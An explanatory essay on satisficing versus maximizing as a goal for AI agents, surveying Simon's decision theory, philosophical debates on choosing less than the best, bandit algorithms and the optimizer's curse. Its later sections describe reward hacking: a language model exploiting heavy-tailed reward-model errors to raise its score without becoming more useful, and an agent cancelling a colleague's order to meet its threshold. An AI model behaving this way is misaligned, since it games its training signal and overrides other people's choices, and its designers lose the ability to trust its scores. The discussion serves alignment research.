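# Sufficiency instead of maximization as a design target for AI agents

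## What it means for an agent to aim at enough

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its designers can ask it for as much as possible of something, such as profit or points in a game, or they can give it a *sufficiency objective*, a goal that specifies an amount or a probability that counts as enough. Economists and psychologists have used the idea of aiming for enough since the middle of the twentieth century to describe how people and firms decide, and moral philosophers have argued over whether a person may knowingly do less good than possible. AI researchers borrowed the idea to keep a capable agent from pursuing a simple goal without end.

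Suppose an office manager asks an agent to supply 100 paperclips. Before the agent can act, somebody has to turn the request into an *objective*, a rule that scores the possible outcomes. The obvious rule, one point per paperclip delivered, leaves out the target of 100, so 101 paperclips score higher than 100, and a million score higher still. A *maximizer*, an agent that picks the option with the highest expected score on its objective, would keep going after the hundredth paperclip. A *satisficer* accepts an option once it meets a *threshold*, the level that counts as enough, even if a better option exists. With the threshold set at 100 paperclips, it can order a box from a stationery shop and stop looking.

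Because plans can fail, a maximizer ranks them by *expected utility*, the average of its scores for a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the value of a plan P as V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is its score. If each paperclip scores one point, ordering a box that brings 100 paperclips with probability 0.95 and none otherwise has an expected utility of 95. Building a paperclip machine that brings 10,000 with probability 0.2 and none otherwise has an expected utility of 2,000. The maximizer builds the machine, even though the office manager gets nothing four times out of five. A satisficer that requires a 90% chance of at least 100 paperclips orders the box.

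That satisficer sets its threshold on a probability, but a threshold can also apply to other quantities. Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who named satisficing, considered several versions in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), a draft for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He considered requiring that every possible outcome of a plan reach some level k, that the average reach k, or that the probability of falling below k stay small. If k is 100 paperclips, a coin flip between 200 paperclips and none passes the test on the average, but it fails the other two because it has a half chance of yielding none.

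The paperclip count is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that designers give an agent in place of what they want. Paperclips are easy to count, but the office manager presumably wants papers that stay together, at a reasonable price and without disruption to the office.

### Simon's account of satisficing

Simon encountered proxy goals before he developed a theory of thresholds. In 1934 and 1935 he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department managed jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the program's purpose but kept quarrelling over how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. The textbook answer was to shift money from one use to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled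 that the managers could not do this because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either use. The public works manager saw a playground as green space in a crowded city, while the recreation manager saw it as a place where children could play together under adult guidance. Each judged spending by a smaller goal that fitted that view.

Cases like this supplied the theme of Simon's book *Administrative Behavior*. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)*, traces the first statement of satisficing to that book, in 1947. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace the word itself to a 1956 article. Simon himself thought the book treated bounded rationality, his term for decision-making with limited knowledge and computing power, largely as a leftover category for whatever fell short of omniscience.

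Simon proposed a replacement for the standard theory of choice in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the published version of the RAND draft. The standard theory required a decision-maker to know all the options, work out what would follow from each and rank the results on a single consistent scale. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. His replacement relies on the *aspiration level*, a term from psychology for how good a result a person aims to get. The agent examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. The level rises if acceptable options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find, which helps keep the agent from searching forever for an option that does not exist.

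Simon's main example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, so an offer of that much or more scores 1 and a lower offer scores 0. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 therefore score the same, though any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. Simon gives two replies to this objection. The first is that buyers come one after another, and the seller may have to answer each before hearing from the next. The choice is then between $16,000 now and an unknown offer later, and a threshold settles it with almost no calculation. The second is that a score of 1 or 0 might be a fair approximation to a smoother scale on which extra money is worth less and less. Only the second reply concerns what the seller wants, since the first would also apply to someone who wanted every dollar they could get.

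In an appendix, Simon showed that the seller's best acceptance price each day equals what the seller can expect to receive by refusing that day's offer and setting the best acceptance prices from then on. Suppose that each day brings one offer, either $12,000 or $18,000 with equal probability, and that the house must be sold by the third day. On day three the seller takes any offer, which averages $15,000, so the acceptance price on day two is $15,000. Reaching day two with the house unsold is therefore worth the average of $18,000 and $15,000, or $16,500, which is the acceptance price on day one. The method works backward from the deadline and requires the probabilities of all future offers. Simon thought that real sellers, who don't know these probabilities, would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. Artinger and colleagues describe a similar pattern among used-car dealers,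 citing a 2016 study in which Artinger and Gigerenzer found that virtually all dealers in an online market started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold.

Simon used chess to show how much work a threshold can save. He estimated that from the middle of a game, the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. A player can instead look for a move that forces one of some clearly won positions. In the two positions that Simon tried, this cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100. The player can choose a good move without establishing which move is best. Decades later, Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, tested a satisficing model of this kind on hundreds of millions of moves by highly experienced players, and found that the moves fitted the model and contradicted maximization.

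A threshold also spares the agent from comparing unlike things. Simon's example is a choice between jobs that differ in salary, climate, prestige and so on. A maximizer has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another, whereas a satisficer can set a minimum for each and take a job that meets them all. The paperclip agent could likewise have a minimum quantity, a maximum price and a delivery date, and nobody would need to decide how many paperclips a day's delay is worth.

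In nearly all of this, the agent stops early because it lacks the ability or resources to go on. In 1957 Simon described people who "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A house seller with a perfect forecast of future offers may well have no reason to take $16,000. Similarly, if the paperclip agent settles for a box of 100 only because it cannot work out how to get more, faster hardware or a better planning algorithm will change what it does. Designers who want the agent to stop at 100 however capable it becomes need to put the limit in the goal itself.

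### Search, goal and permission

"Satisficing" can refer to a way of searching or to a goal that is fully met at some level. Philosophers also use it for a moral or rational permission to do less than the best. An agent can have any one of these without the others, and it is easy to switch between them by accident in an argument.

The seller in Simon's appendix searches like an agent that aims at enough, but uses the acceptance price to get as much money as possible. If offers of $25,000 and $26,000 arrived on the same day, the seller would take the higher one, so no price counts as complete success. The seller also has no permission to make a second-rate choice, having calculated the best acceptance price and followed it. The employer in what mathematicians call the secretary problem likewise uses a threshold to pursue the best result. The employer sees applicants in random order, can only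 rank them against those seen so far, and must accept or reject each on the spot. As Artinger and colleagues explain, the employer has the best chance of hiring the top applicant by rejecting roughly the first 37% and then taking the first one who is better than all of those.

A paperclip agent with unlimited computing power and a complete list of plans illustrates sufficiency in the goal alone. Its objective assigns 1 to any outcome with at least 100 paperclips and 0 to any other, and it picks the plan with the highest probability of scoring 1. A 200th paperclip adds nothing to its score. But it examines every plan before choosing, and it will reject a plan with a 99% chance of success if another offers 99.1%. In the terms used above, it is a maximizer with a sufficiency objective. This combination is unfamiliar and causes a good deal of confusion, though economists have modeled such agents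 for decades. Karl Borch's decision-maker of 1968, for example, wants only to make bankruptcy as unlikely as possible.

An agent can have a modest goal and still never stop searching if it must be certain that it has met the goal. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it does not know, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) replaced the usual aim of collecting the most reward with the aim of finding an option whose average reward is above a threshold. If the agent must be certain that it has found one, it keeps exploring for as long as the problem lasts, but if a chosen level of confidence is enough, it explores only a finite number of times. They also showed that these threshold problems are equivalent to standard bandit problems with maximizing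 objectives, and they solved them with modified versions of an algorithm built for maximizing.

Permission, by contrast, concerns how to judge a choice, not how the agent made it. Suppose a donor can give a charity $100 or $1,000, knows that the larger gift would do more good, and thinks that more good is always better, but gives $100. The donor didn't need to search, because both options were known, and never reached a point where more good stopped mattering. Some moral theories permit the donor to do less than the best in this way, and stricter ones do not.

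The rational version of this permission differs from a defence of stopping a search early, though the two are easy to confuse. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) addresses the puzzle that a limited agent can deliberate rationally and, as a result, seem to act irrationally. One response weakens the standards for action so that a merely decent option becomes permissible. Thorstad instead defends judging the deliberation separately from the act. On that view, the seller who stops at $16,000 may have searched rationally, but whether $16,000 was the right price to take remains open.

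AI designers took up the idea mainly for its effect on an agent's goal. If every additional paperclip raises the agent's score, more steel, money or computing power always seems useful. Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* contrasts an agent of this kind, which would get all the utility it could out of the universe, with a satisficer whose target is an expected 9 paperclips. The satisficer can stop once it is 90% sure of having built ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. A later research project, introduced in *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, starts from agents whose goal is to make the expected value of some variable equal to a given target, so the objective gives them no reason to exceed it. Extra resources may still be useful to such agents. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, points out that an agent with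 ten paperclips to make can always try to become more certain that there are ten.

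## Can it be rational or right to choose less than the best?

Simon's satisficers stop looking early, but they don't turn down something better that they have already found. If several of a firm's known alternatives reach its aspiration level, Simon has the firm take the best of them. In the 1980s the American philosopher Michael Slote defended the bolder idea that a person who knows of a better option may reasonably choose a worse one because it is good enough. He proposed it first for morality and then for choices that affect only the chooser, most fully in his 1989 book *Beyond Optimizing*. The donor who gives $100 instead of $1,000 needs this kind of permission.

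### Slote's case for moderation

*Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (Slote, 1985) describes an office worker who has free snacks in a refrigerator beside the desk. It is the middle of the afternoon, and the worker had a good lunch and is neither hungry nor full, but would enjoy a snack. The worker isn't dieting, saving room for dinner or too busy to eat, but still takes nothing. Slote thinks that most people do this now and then, and that it is not irrational. He calls the habit moderation. An ascetic tries to have little enjoyment, whereas a moderate person wants a reasonable amount and stops there. The followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus also recommended modest desires, but only because they expected a more pleasant life from them, whereas Slote's worker gets nothing in return for skipping the snack.

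A snack is so minor that the worker may not see going without it as a loss, so Slote turns to fairy tales. A hero who can wish for anything asks for enough money to keep the family comfortable for life. The hero can admit that a larger sum would leave them better off, yet readers don't usually find the wish foolish. Slote also adapts Simon's example of a house sale. A buyer makes a firm offer that the seller considers good enough. The estate agent thinks the seller is out of town, so the buyer expects to wait three or four days for an answer. The seller is actually at home and could use those days to see whether a higher offer comes in, without losing the first. Waiting has the higher expected utility, but the seller accepts at once.

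Slote says in a footnote that a moderate seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 can take the $90,000, even though his argument seems to invite the opposite conclusion. Holding out for more money looks like "grubbing" to him, but accepting money already on offer does not, and real sellers can never be sure that they won't need the extra $10,000. His clearest case of refusing the better of two certain options when the stakes are large is therefore the fairy tale, which removes that doubt by stipulating that the magic wish covers everything the hero will ever need.

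### What reason is there to take the worse option?

Philip Pettit, who debated Slote at a 1984 symposium, granted that the moderate person has a reason to choose moderate wealth, since it is good enough. But great wealth is good enough too, so the person has no reason to choose moderate wealth *over* great wealth, and Pettit concluded that the choice is irrational. His objection applies when the person knows that both options are available. He did not object to people settling for the best option they have found so far. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, describes a consensus that this is acceptable if the option is good enough, and includes Pettit in it.

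Slote's first reply is that people often choose one option over another without any reason to prefer it. Otherwise they would get stuck like Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal piles of hay in an old puzzle. Slote recalls reading that Arthur Balfour, the British statesman, once spent twenty minutes looking for a reason to prefer one of two staircases up to a party. This reply is weak because neither staircase was better, whereas in Pettit's case there is a reason to choose one option and, so far, none to choose the other.

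The second reply gives the missing reason, which is that great wealth is much more than the moderate person needs. To show that lack of need can motivate people on its own, Slote imagines someone choosing between one and two free copies of the morning paper. Many people would take one, even if a second copy would be no trouble to carry and nobody else would miss it. They would be equally well off either way, so well-being can't explain the choice. A critic might accept lack of need only as a way to break ties. Slote thinks that position is unstable, because he sees no ground for accepting lack of need as a reason while denying that it could ever outweigh a gain in well-being. He may be right that it *could*, but the newspaper example doesn't show that it ever does. To show that, he has to return to the snack and the wish, which are the cases in dispute.

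Treating "more than I need" as a reason also has a drawback, because a defender of maximizing can add it to the list of things the person cares about. Byron describes the general strategy in *Satisficing and Maximizing*. The defender counts whatever makes an option good enough as part of its value, and the option then comes out as the best. Slote objects that this confuses what people want with what is good for them. Someone who dies to save others may be doing what they most want to do, but nobody concludes that dying was best for them. That seems correct about well-being, but expected utility theory doesn't require agents to pursue their own well-being. If an agent's utility falls when it takes more than it needs, it maximizes by taking less.

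Tucker argues that, for this sort of reason, the two sides often talk past each other. Some people want as much of a good as possible but accept less because of something else they care about, such as another person's rights. A satisficer in Tucker's strict sense aims at a certain amount of the good purely for its own sake, and takes the lesser option because it meets that aim. Tucker thinks that existing defenses of satisficing, Slote's included, support at most the first kind of choice. He restates Pettit's objection to the second kind as two premises:

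- Whenever one option is better than a good-enough alternative, there is some reason to choose the better one.
- When there is a reason to choose one option over another, taking the other is appropriate only if some countervailing consideration supports it.

Together these premises rule out strict satisficing. The second is easier to doubt, because a reason can make something worth doing without making it a mistake not to do it. A person may have a good reason to learn Portuguese, for instance, and make no mistake by never learning it. The case is harder when a person compares two options directly and takes the one they rank lower. Tucker thinks that the main objections to strict satisficing fail, but that nobody has yet given a good argument for it.

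### Stopping for the sake of a larger goal

In *Two Views of Satisficing*, Slote contrasts his position with the more common view that satisficing makes sense only as part of a larger plan to get the most. Schmidtz (1992) defends the common view in *Rationality within Reason*. He distinguishes local optimizing, which means making one part of life go as well as possible, from global optimizing, which means making life as a whole go as well as possible. A house hunter also has children, a job and friends, and a relentless search for the perfect house would take time and energy from all of them. So the global optimizer sets a standard for houses, takes one that meets it and turns to something else.

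This argument defends the rule for ending the search, but not a preference for the worse of two known houses. Schmidtz imagines a seller who receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time and prefers the larger. That $200,000 is satisfactory is no reason to choose it, because $210,000 is satisfactory too, and "since this is not a difference, it cannot make a difference either." Schmidtz also argues that Slote's impatient seller looks sensible because people's intuitions about such sales come from real housing markets, where turning down a good offer is dangerous. Slote therefore can't stipulate that the danger is absent and still rely on the intuition.

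Schmidtz also separates satisficing from moderation, which Slote conflates. Moderation concerns how much a person wants, and satisficing concerns how they pursue it. Someone who would be satisfied with nothing less than a million dollars by age thirty is an immoderate satisficer. Someone who wants only a modest bundle of goods, and looks for the best way to get it, is a moderate optimizer. This distinction helps explain another of Slote's examples, a woman who wants to be as good a lawyer as her mother but has no wish to be as good as she can. She may care about things other than law, or find her mother's example easier to follow than an abstract ideal of excellence. Schmidtz allows that she may even want moderation itself. She doesn't have to choose something she thinks is worse overall in any of these cases.

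Some choices have no best option. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that waiting one more day would always be better. An immortal who always waits will never drink the wine, so he has to pick some day, perhaps New Year's Eve, knowing that the next day would have been better. Schmidtz thinks this is rational, because the only alternative is never picking a day, which is worse. The example is an exception to the rule against knowingly passing up something better, but it doesn't support declining the best option when there is one.

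### Dreier's split between rationality and ethics

In *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, Dreier (2004) writes that none of the standard examples has ever struck him as rational satisficing. In one, Hannah can't wait indefinitely to sell her house, so she decides to take the first bid above $200,000. Like the seller in Simon's appendix, she could be a maximizer.

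The underlying worry is that choosing the good enough over the better requires a way to say which option is better that doesn't already settle what to aim at. Dreier's main argument about rational choice draws on the foundations of decision theory, where a utility is usually just a number representing the strength of an agent's preferences. Many theorists take preferring something to mean being disposed to choose it. In Byron's example, a person has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz and prefers the Zinfandel, all things considered. If this person calmly opens the Shiraz, an observer would conclude that they preferred the Shiraz. Slote can say that the Zinfandel would have given more enjoyment, but then enjoyment is only one of the things the person cares about.

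Ethical satisficing faces a similar threat. Dreier borrows an argument from Philippa Foot, a critic of utilitarianism, to question whether people can identify morally better outcomes without first deciding what a moral person should aim at. He thinks ethical satisficing survives because of *supererogation*, the idea that some acts go beyond duty. Most people would say that running into a burning building to save a stranger is better than calling the fire department, but that only the call is required. They distinguish what is morally better from what is morally required, so a person can do everything required without doing what is better.

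Dreier, Schmidtz, Byron and Jan Narveson all deny that satisficing can be rational in itself, according to Metapsychology's review of *Satisficing and Maximizing*, the 2004 collection that contains Dreier's chapter.

### Satisficing consequentialism

Consequentialist theories judge an act by its outcome. In the usual version, an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. By that standard, going to the cinema is usually wrong, because the ticket money could do more good elsewhere. Slote proposed in 1984 that an act is right if and only if its outcome is good enough, meaning that the outcome's value is at or above some threshold.

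The threshold can be absolute, a fixed amount of good, or comparative, a share of the best available outcome. Slote's version in the lectures is comparative because the outcome must be very good and close enough to the best. Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, finds the absolute form very attractive if the values are subjective, as in Slote's after-lunch example. He also warns that a principle can suit one kind of value and not another. Nietzsche wanted society to maximize the excellence of its most excellent members, which is at least intelligible, but nobody thinks it should maximize the happiness of its happiest members.

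Either form can permit someone to make an outcome worse for no benefit. Suppose a truck is carrying vaccine that will save 10 children if nobody interferes. A bystander can press a button that sends part of the load astray, so that only 6 children survive, and gains nothing by doing so. If T is 5 lives, doing nothing is right because 10 ≥ 5, and pressing the button is also right because 6 ≥ 5. A comparative threshold of half the best outcome gives the same answer, since half of 10 is 5. Philosophers call such an act the gratuitous prevention of goodness. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulated several versions of the theory and found that each lets people bring about a lesser outcome in order to prevent a better one.

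Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Tim Mulgan argued that Slote's theory can demand less of people in practice only if it also endorses plainly unacceptable acts. Suppose a person could save 12 strangers by giving away most of their savings, or 4 by making a modest gift. A theory that permits the modest gift can't set T above 4 lives, or above a third of the best outcome. But either threshold lets the bystander divert vaccine until only 4 of the 10 children survive. In *Rethinking Demandingness*, Case denies that satisficing consequentialism is less demanding than the maximizing version.

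The natural repair is to permit a worse outcome only if the better one would require some sacrifice from the agent. Bradley argues that repairs based on personal sacrifice also fail. The simplest one certainly does, because if the truck were blocking the bystander's bus, a few minutes' delay would be enough of a sacrifice to excuse the deaths of four children. An acceptable version needs a rule for how large a sacrifice excuses how much lost good, and with that rule in place, the original threshold on outcomes has little effect on which choices are permitted.

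### Limiting effort instead of results

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, notes that Rogers answered Bradley in 2010 with a more complicated version of the traditional theory, and proposes a different structure that puts the threshold on what morality can require of a person. An act is permissible if and only if it does at least as much good as every alternative that requires no more willpower than a set amount, X, or than the act itself, whichever is higher. This gives the correct verdict in the vaccine case, since leaving the button alone takes no willpower and saves more children.

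The table applies the rule to the charitable gift, with invented numbers and a ceiling X of 20 units of willpower.

| Act | Lives saved | Willpower needed | Permissible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give nothing | 0 | 0 | No |
| Modest gift | 4 | 20 | Yes |
| Most of one's savings, to the best charity | 12 | 50 | Yes |
| Most of one's savings, to a weaker charity | 8 | 50 | No |

The last row has the awkward implication that a person who saves 8 lives with great effort acts wrongly, while one who saves 4 with little effort does not. Chappell intends this, because otherwise people who went beyond their duty could waste good at will. Still, by ordinary moral standards, saving the 8 lives would probably be admirable but inefficient, not wrong. *When Enough Is Not Enough* proposes a third kind of threshold, on the ratio between the good an act does and the burden it places on the agent.

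Chappell measures burdens by willpower rather than money or welfare. He compares a person who has never considered donating a large part of their savings with one who set up the same donation while sleepwalking and need only refrain from cancelling it. Both would lose the same amount, but the second needs less willpower. A fixed limit on effort would let selfish people do too little, because they find even small favors difficult, so Chappell ties the limit to the effort each person would need to show adequate concern for others. A callous person therefore has a high limit, which falls as they become kinder. This also handles the case of a person who would struggle to resist a malicious wish to press the button, because their limit rises enough to cover the effort of resisting.

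Chappell thinks the most serious objection to his rule concerns hobbies. Training for a marathon takes willpower, and a person could nearly always do more good by using that willpower for charity, so his rule seems to forbid the marathon. He answers that a lifelong policy of never pursuing such projects would be very hard to keep up, but he calls this answer a sketch and doesn't claim it is decisive. His reply to Bradley, the most developed one, also concedes that maximizing consequentialism is correct about what people have most reason to do, while holding that satisficing is correct about when they deserve blame.

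### From a person's reasons to a designer's reasons

Chappell's reason for a limit doesn't apply to the paperclip agent, since the office manager isn't trying to spare the agent's willpower. But the form of his rule might still be useful. If money replaced willpower in the rule, the agent would have to get the best result its budget allows. A designer would need to remove the part about acts that cost more than X, because it lets an agent exceed its budget as long as it spends the extra money well.

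Bradley's objection applies to AI agents almost unchanged. Suppose the agent may carry out any plan that leaves the office with at least 100 paperclips, and a colleague has already ordered 500. The agent may then cancel the colleague's order and buy a box of 100. The threshold limits how much the agent has to achieve but doesn't stop it from interfering with what other people achieve. If the office manager cares about such interference, the objective has to account for it.

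Pettit's question is less of a problem for a designer, because the reason for stopping doesn't have to be the agent's own. A company may limit employees to $200 a night for hotels. An employee who would enjoy a better room may have no personal reason to prefer the cheaper one, but the company has a good reason for the limit. Likewise, the office manager has reasons to want an agent that stops at 100 paperclips, because the office has no use for a million and a capable agent that kept going could do a lot of damage. This doesn't show that stopping is rational from the agent's point of view, but the manager can justify the design without showing that.

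Whether the agent has a reason of its own to stop depends on where the designer puts the limit. If its score stops rising at 100 paperclips, it is a moderate optimizer in Schmidtz's terms, and it isn't choosing anything worse by stopping there. (Its goal is moderate only because the number is small, and a threshold of a trillion paperclips would have the same form.) But if the score keeps rising and a separate rule requires the agent to accept 100, the agent resembles Slote's hero, and the arguments of Pettit and Dreier apply to it because nothing in its goal favors stopping. The design may still be a good one, but the designer can't rely on the agent's goal to keep it following the rule.

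People often revise limits of this sort. In Schmidtz's example, a house hunter who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may decide that the original standard was too pessimistic and raise it. That is sensible when the standard serves a larger aim. An agent that treated 100 paperclips as a step toward a larger goal of getting the most would have the same reason to raise its target.

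## When search costs and faulty measures favour a limit

Schmidtz's house hunter sets a standard to save time and energy for other things, so the right standard depends on how much of both a longer search would use. In simple cases the right standard can be calculated, which is why many economists regard Simon's satisficer as an ordinary maximizer. A separate, statistical argument for a limit is that when an agent ranks plans by a faulty measure, searching harder for the top score can leave its designers worse off.

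### The cost of another offer

Suppose a seller receives offers one at a time, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and pays a cost c for each. If the best offer so far is R, another one helps only if it is higher than R. That happens with probability 1 − R, and the average improvement is then (1 − R)/2, so one more offer brings an expected gain of (1 − R)²/2. The seller should keep looking while this gain exceeds the cost, which puts the best threshold at the point where

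(1 − R)²/2 = c.

With c = 0.02, (1 − R)² is 0.04, so R is 0.8. The table compares this threshold with others at the same cost.

| Threshold | Average number of offers | Average price accepted | Average search cost | Price minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

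The threshold of 0.8 gives the highest price after search costs. Economists conclude that a seller who uses it is a maximizer, like the one in Simon's appendix, and that satisficing needs no separate theory.

Simon replied in his Nobel lecture that this makes the problem harder, because the seller has to estimate both the cost of search and its return in a situation that was already too complicated to optimize. Mistakes in the estimate can be expensive. If offers never exceed 0.75, a seller who waits for 0.8 will pay 0.02 per offer forever, when the best threshold would have been about 0.58. Gathering data for a better estimate also costs something, so the seller would need to estimate how much data to gather, and so on. Simon's adjustable aspiration level avoids this regress.

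The economists seem right about the threshold's purpose, and Simon seems right about how a real agent could arrive at one. But neither account gives an AI designer a lasting limit, because the best threshold would rise from 0.8 to 0.98 if hardware cut the resources needed to examine each option by a factor of 100.

### What a learning agent gains by settling

A threshold can save an agent a lot of time in bandit problems, where it learns about its options by trying them. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, consider K options with fixed rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, where trying an option once reveals its reward. After t tries, no algorithm has more than a t/K chance of having found the best option, so with a million options an agent is unlikely to find it for a long time. An agent that settles for the first reward above 0.95 needs about 20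 tries on average, however many options there are.

Russo and Van Roy compare this agent with Thompson sampling, a popular algorithm that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. With a vast number of options, something untried is almost certainly better than anything the algorithm has found, so it keeps trying new options and never benefits from what it has learned. They measure *regret*, the total reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, Thompson sampling has a regret of 50, while the satisficing version has at most 10.

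A rough calculation shows where the 10 comes from. An agent that accepts any reward within ε of 1 searches for about 1/ε steps and loses half a point on each. After that it loses ε/2 per step over a future worth 100 steps. The total loss, 1/(2ε) + 50ε, is smallest at ε = 0.1, where it equals 10. So the designer has again found the threshold by minimizing total loss, as the economists would expect.

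Other researchers change what counts as a loss. In Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, the agent loses something only when the average reward of its chosen option is below the threshold, and it loses the size of the shortfall. One of their examples is a cloud service whose operator needs 99% of requests to finish on time and has no use for the best possible configuration. Their method, SELECT, runs in rounds:

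- It runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while and picks one of the options that the algorithm tried, at random.
- It tests that option a set number of times.
- It then stays with the option until a cautious estimate of its average reward falls below the threshold, at which point a new round begins.

If a good enough option exists, the expected total shortfall stays below a fixed number however long the agent runs. Without extra information, ordinary regret has no such limit because, as Reverdy and colleagues explain, it must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries. If no option is good enough, SELECT keeps the ordinary guarantee of the algorithm it started from. The bound on the shortfall gets worse as the threshold approaches the best available reward, so much of the advantage is lost when the threshold is demanding.

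This result doesn't mean that the agent collects more reward. If the threshold is 0.8 and the best option is worth 0.9, an agent that settles for 0.8 has no shortfall, but it forgoes 0.1 on every step, which matters only if someone wants the extra reward.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, tried to get both benefits with a simple rule. The agent scores each option by n(E − R), where n is the number of times it has tried the option, E is the average reward so far and R is the aspiration level, and picks the highest score. Suppose one option has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and another 0.6 over two. If R is 0.7, the scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent explores the less familiar option. If R is 0.3, they are 0.7 and 0.6, so it stays with the familiar one even though its average is lower. The rule always finds an option above R eventually. However,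 *ordinary* regret is guaranteed to be finite only if R lies between the best and second-best options, and Simon's objection applies again here because an agent needs prior knowledge of the rewards to set R in that range.

### The optimizer's curse

Search costs justify stopping even when the agent measures everything perfectly. For faulty measurements, the usual starting point is the *optimizer's curse*, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. Suppose an agent has 100 plans whose true values follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The agent sees only a measured value for each plan, equal to the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution.

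The top plan will measure about 3.5 on average. Because true values and errors vary equally, typically half of a high measurement is error, so the plan is worth about 1.8. It will nearly always turn out worse than it measured. A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

In this case the agent should halve its estimates and still pick the highest, because a plan that measures U has an expected true value of U/2, which always rises with U. Among 100 plans, the top-ranked one has an expected true value of 1.8 and the second-ranked only about 1.5. An agent that picks at random among plans measuring at least 2 gets about 1.3 on average, and it too is disappointed if it took the 2 at face value. Examining 10,000 plans instead of 100 raises the expected true value of the top one to 2.7.

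This correction can change the ranking of plans when some measurements are less reliable than others. A plan measured at 3 with an error of standard deviation 2 has an expected value of 0.6, while one measured at 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 has an expected value of 1.6. An agent that knows how its measurements go wrong can make these corrections and keep maximizing, so the case for a limit applies when the agent doesn't know this.

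### Errors that grow with the score

Now suppose that one plan in every 1,000 has a broken gauge that reads 100 whatever the plan is worth. Among 10,000 plans, about ten will have this fault. The maximizer picks one of them and gets an average true value of 0, instead of the 2.7 it would get with working gauges. The agent that accepts any plan measuring at least 2 has nearly 800 to choose from, so it picks a faulty one about one time in 80 and still averages about 1.3. But if its threshold is 6, almost no plan with a working gauge qualifies, and it does as badly as the maximizer. Anyone who knew about the broken gauges would ignore a reading of 100, and maximizing would be best again.

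Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They write the measured score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is an independent error, and study the average of V among options with U above a threshold t. If the error is *light-tailed* (extreme errors are very rare) and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without bound as t rises. The exact condition is slightly stricter than the usual definition of light tails. If the error is *heavy-tailed* (extreme errors are far more common) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of V, the average of V falls back to what a random choice would give, but no lower. A footnote adds that this setup could describe a satisficer choosing at random among acceptable actions,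 so a satisficer with too high a threshold has the same problem as a maximizer.

Kwa and colleagues focused on how developers train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to score well on it. They usually add a penalty for *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the trained model's responses differ from the original's. They hope that a model that stays close to the original can't exploit the reward model's mistakes.

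This hope fails when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average score by 10 if one response in 100 scores 1,000, or if one in 100,000 scores a million. The more extreme the scores, the less often the model has to produce them, and its divergence from the original shrinks toward zero. It can therefore reach any average score while behaving almost exactly as before and being no more useful.

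They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, although their search could have missed rare extremes. Even light-tailed errors can mislead a maximizer if they depend on an option's true value. In another of their examples, the measure is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for mediocre ones. It is right on average at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre options.

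A bounded score prevents the heavy-tailed failure, because no single response can then score a million. The bound has to apply to each response, since the model could reach a bound on the average through a few extreme scores. Bounding can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if both fell outside the bounds.

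### Goals with something missing

A measure can be accurate and still leave out something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a content recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four amounts, but because users' attention is limited, the squares of those amounts can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers use those two as the proxy for total value.

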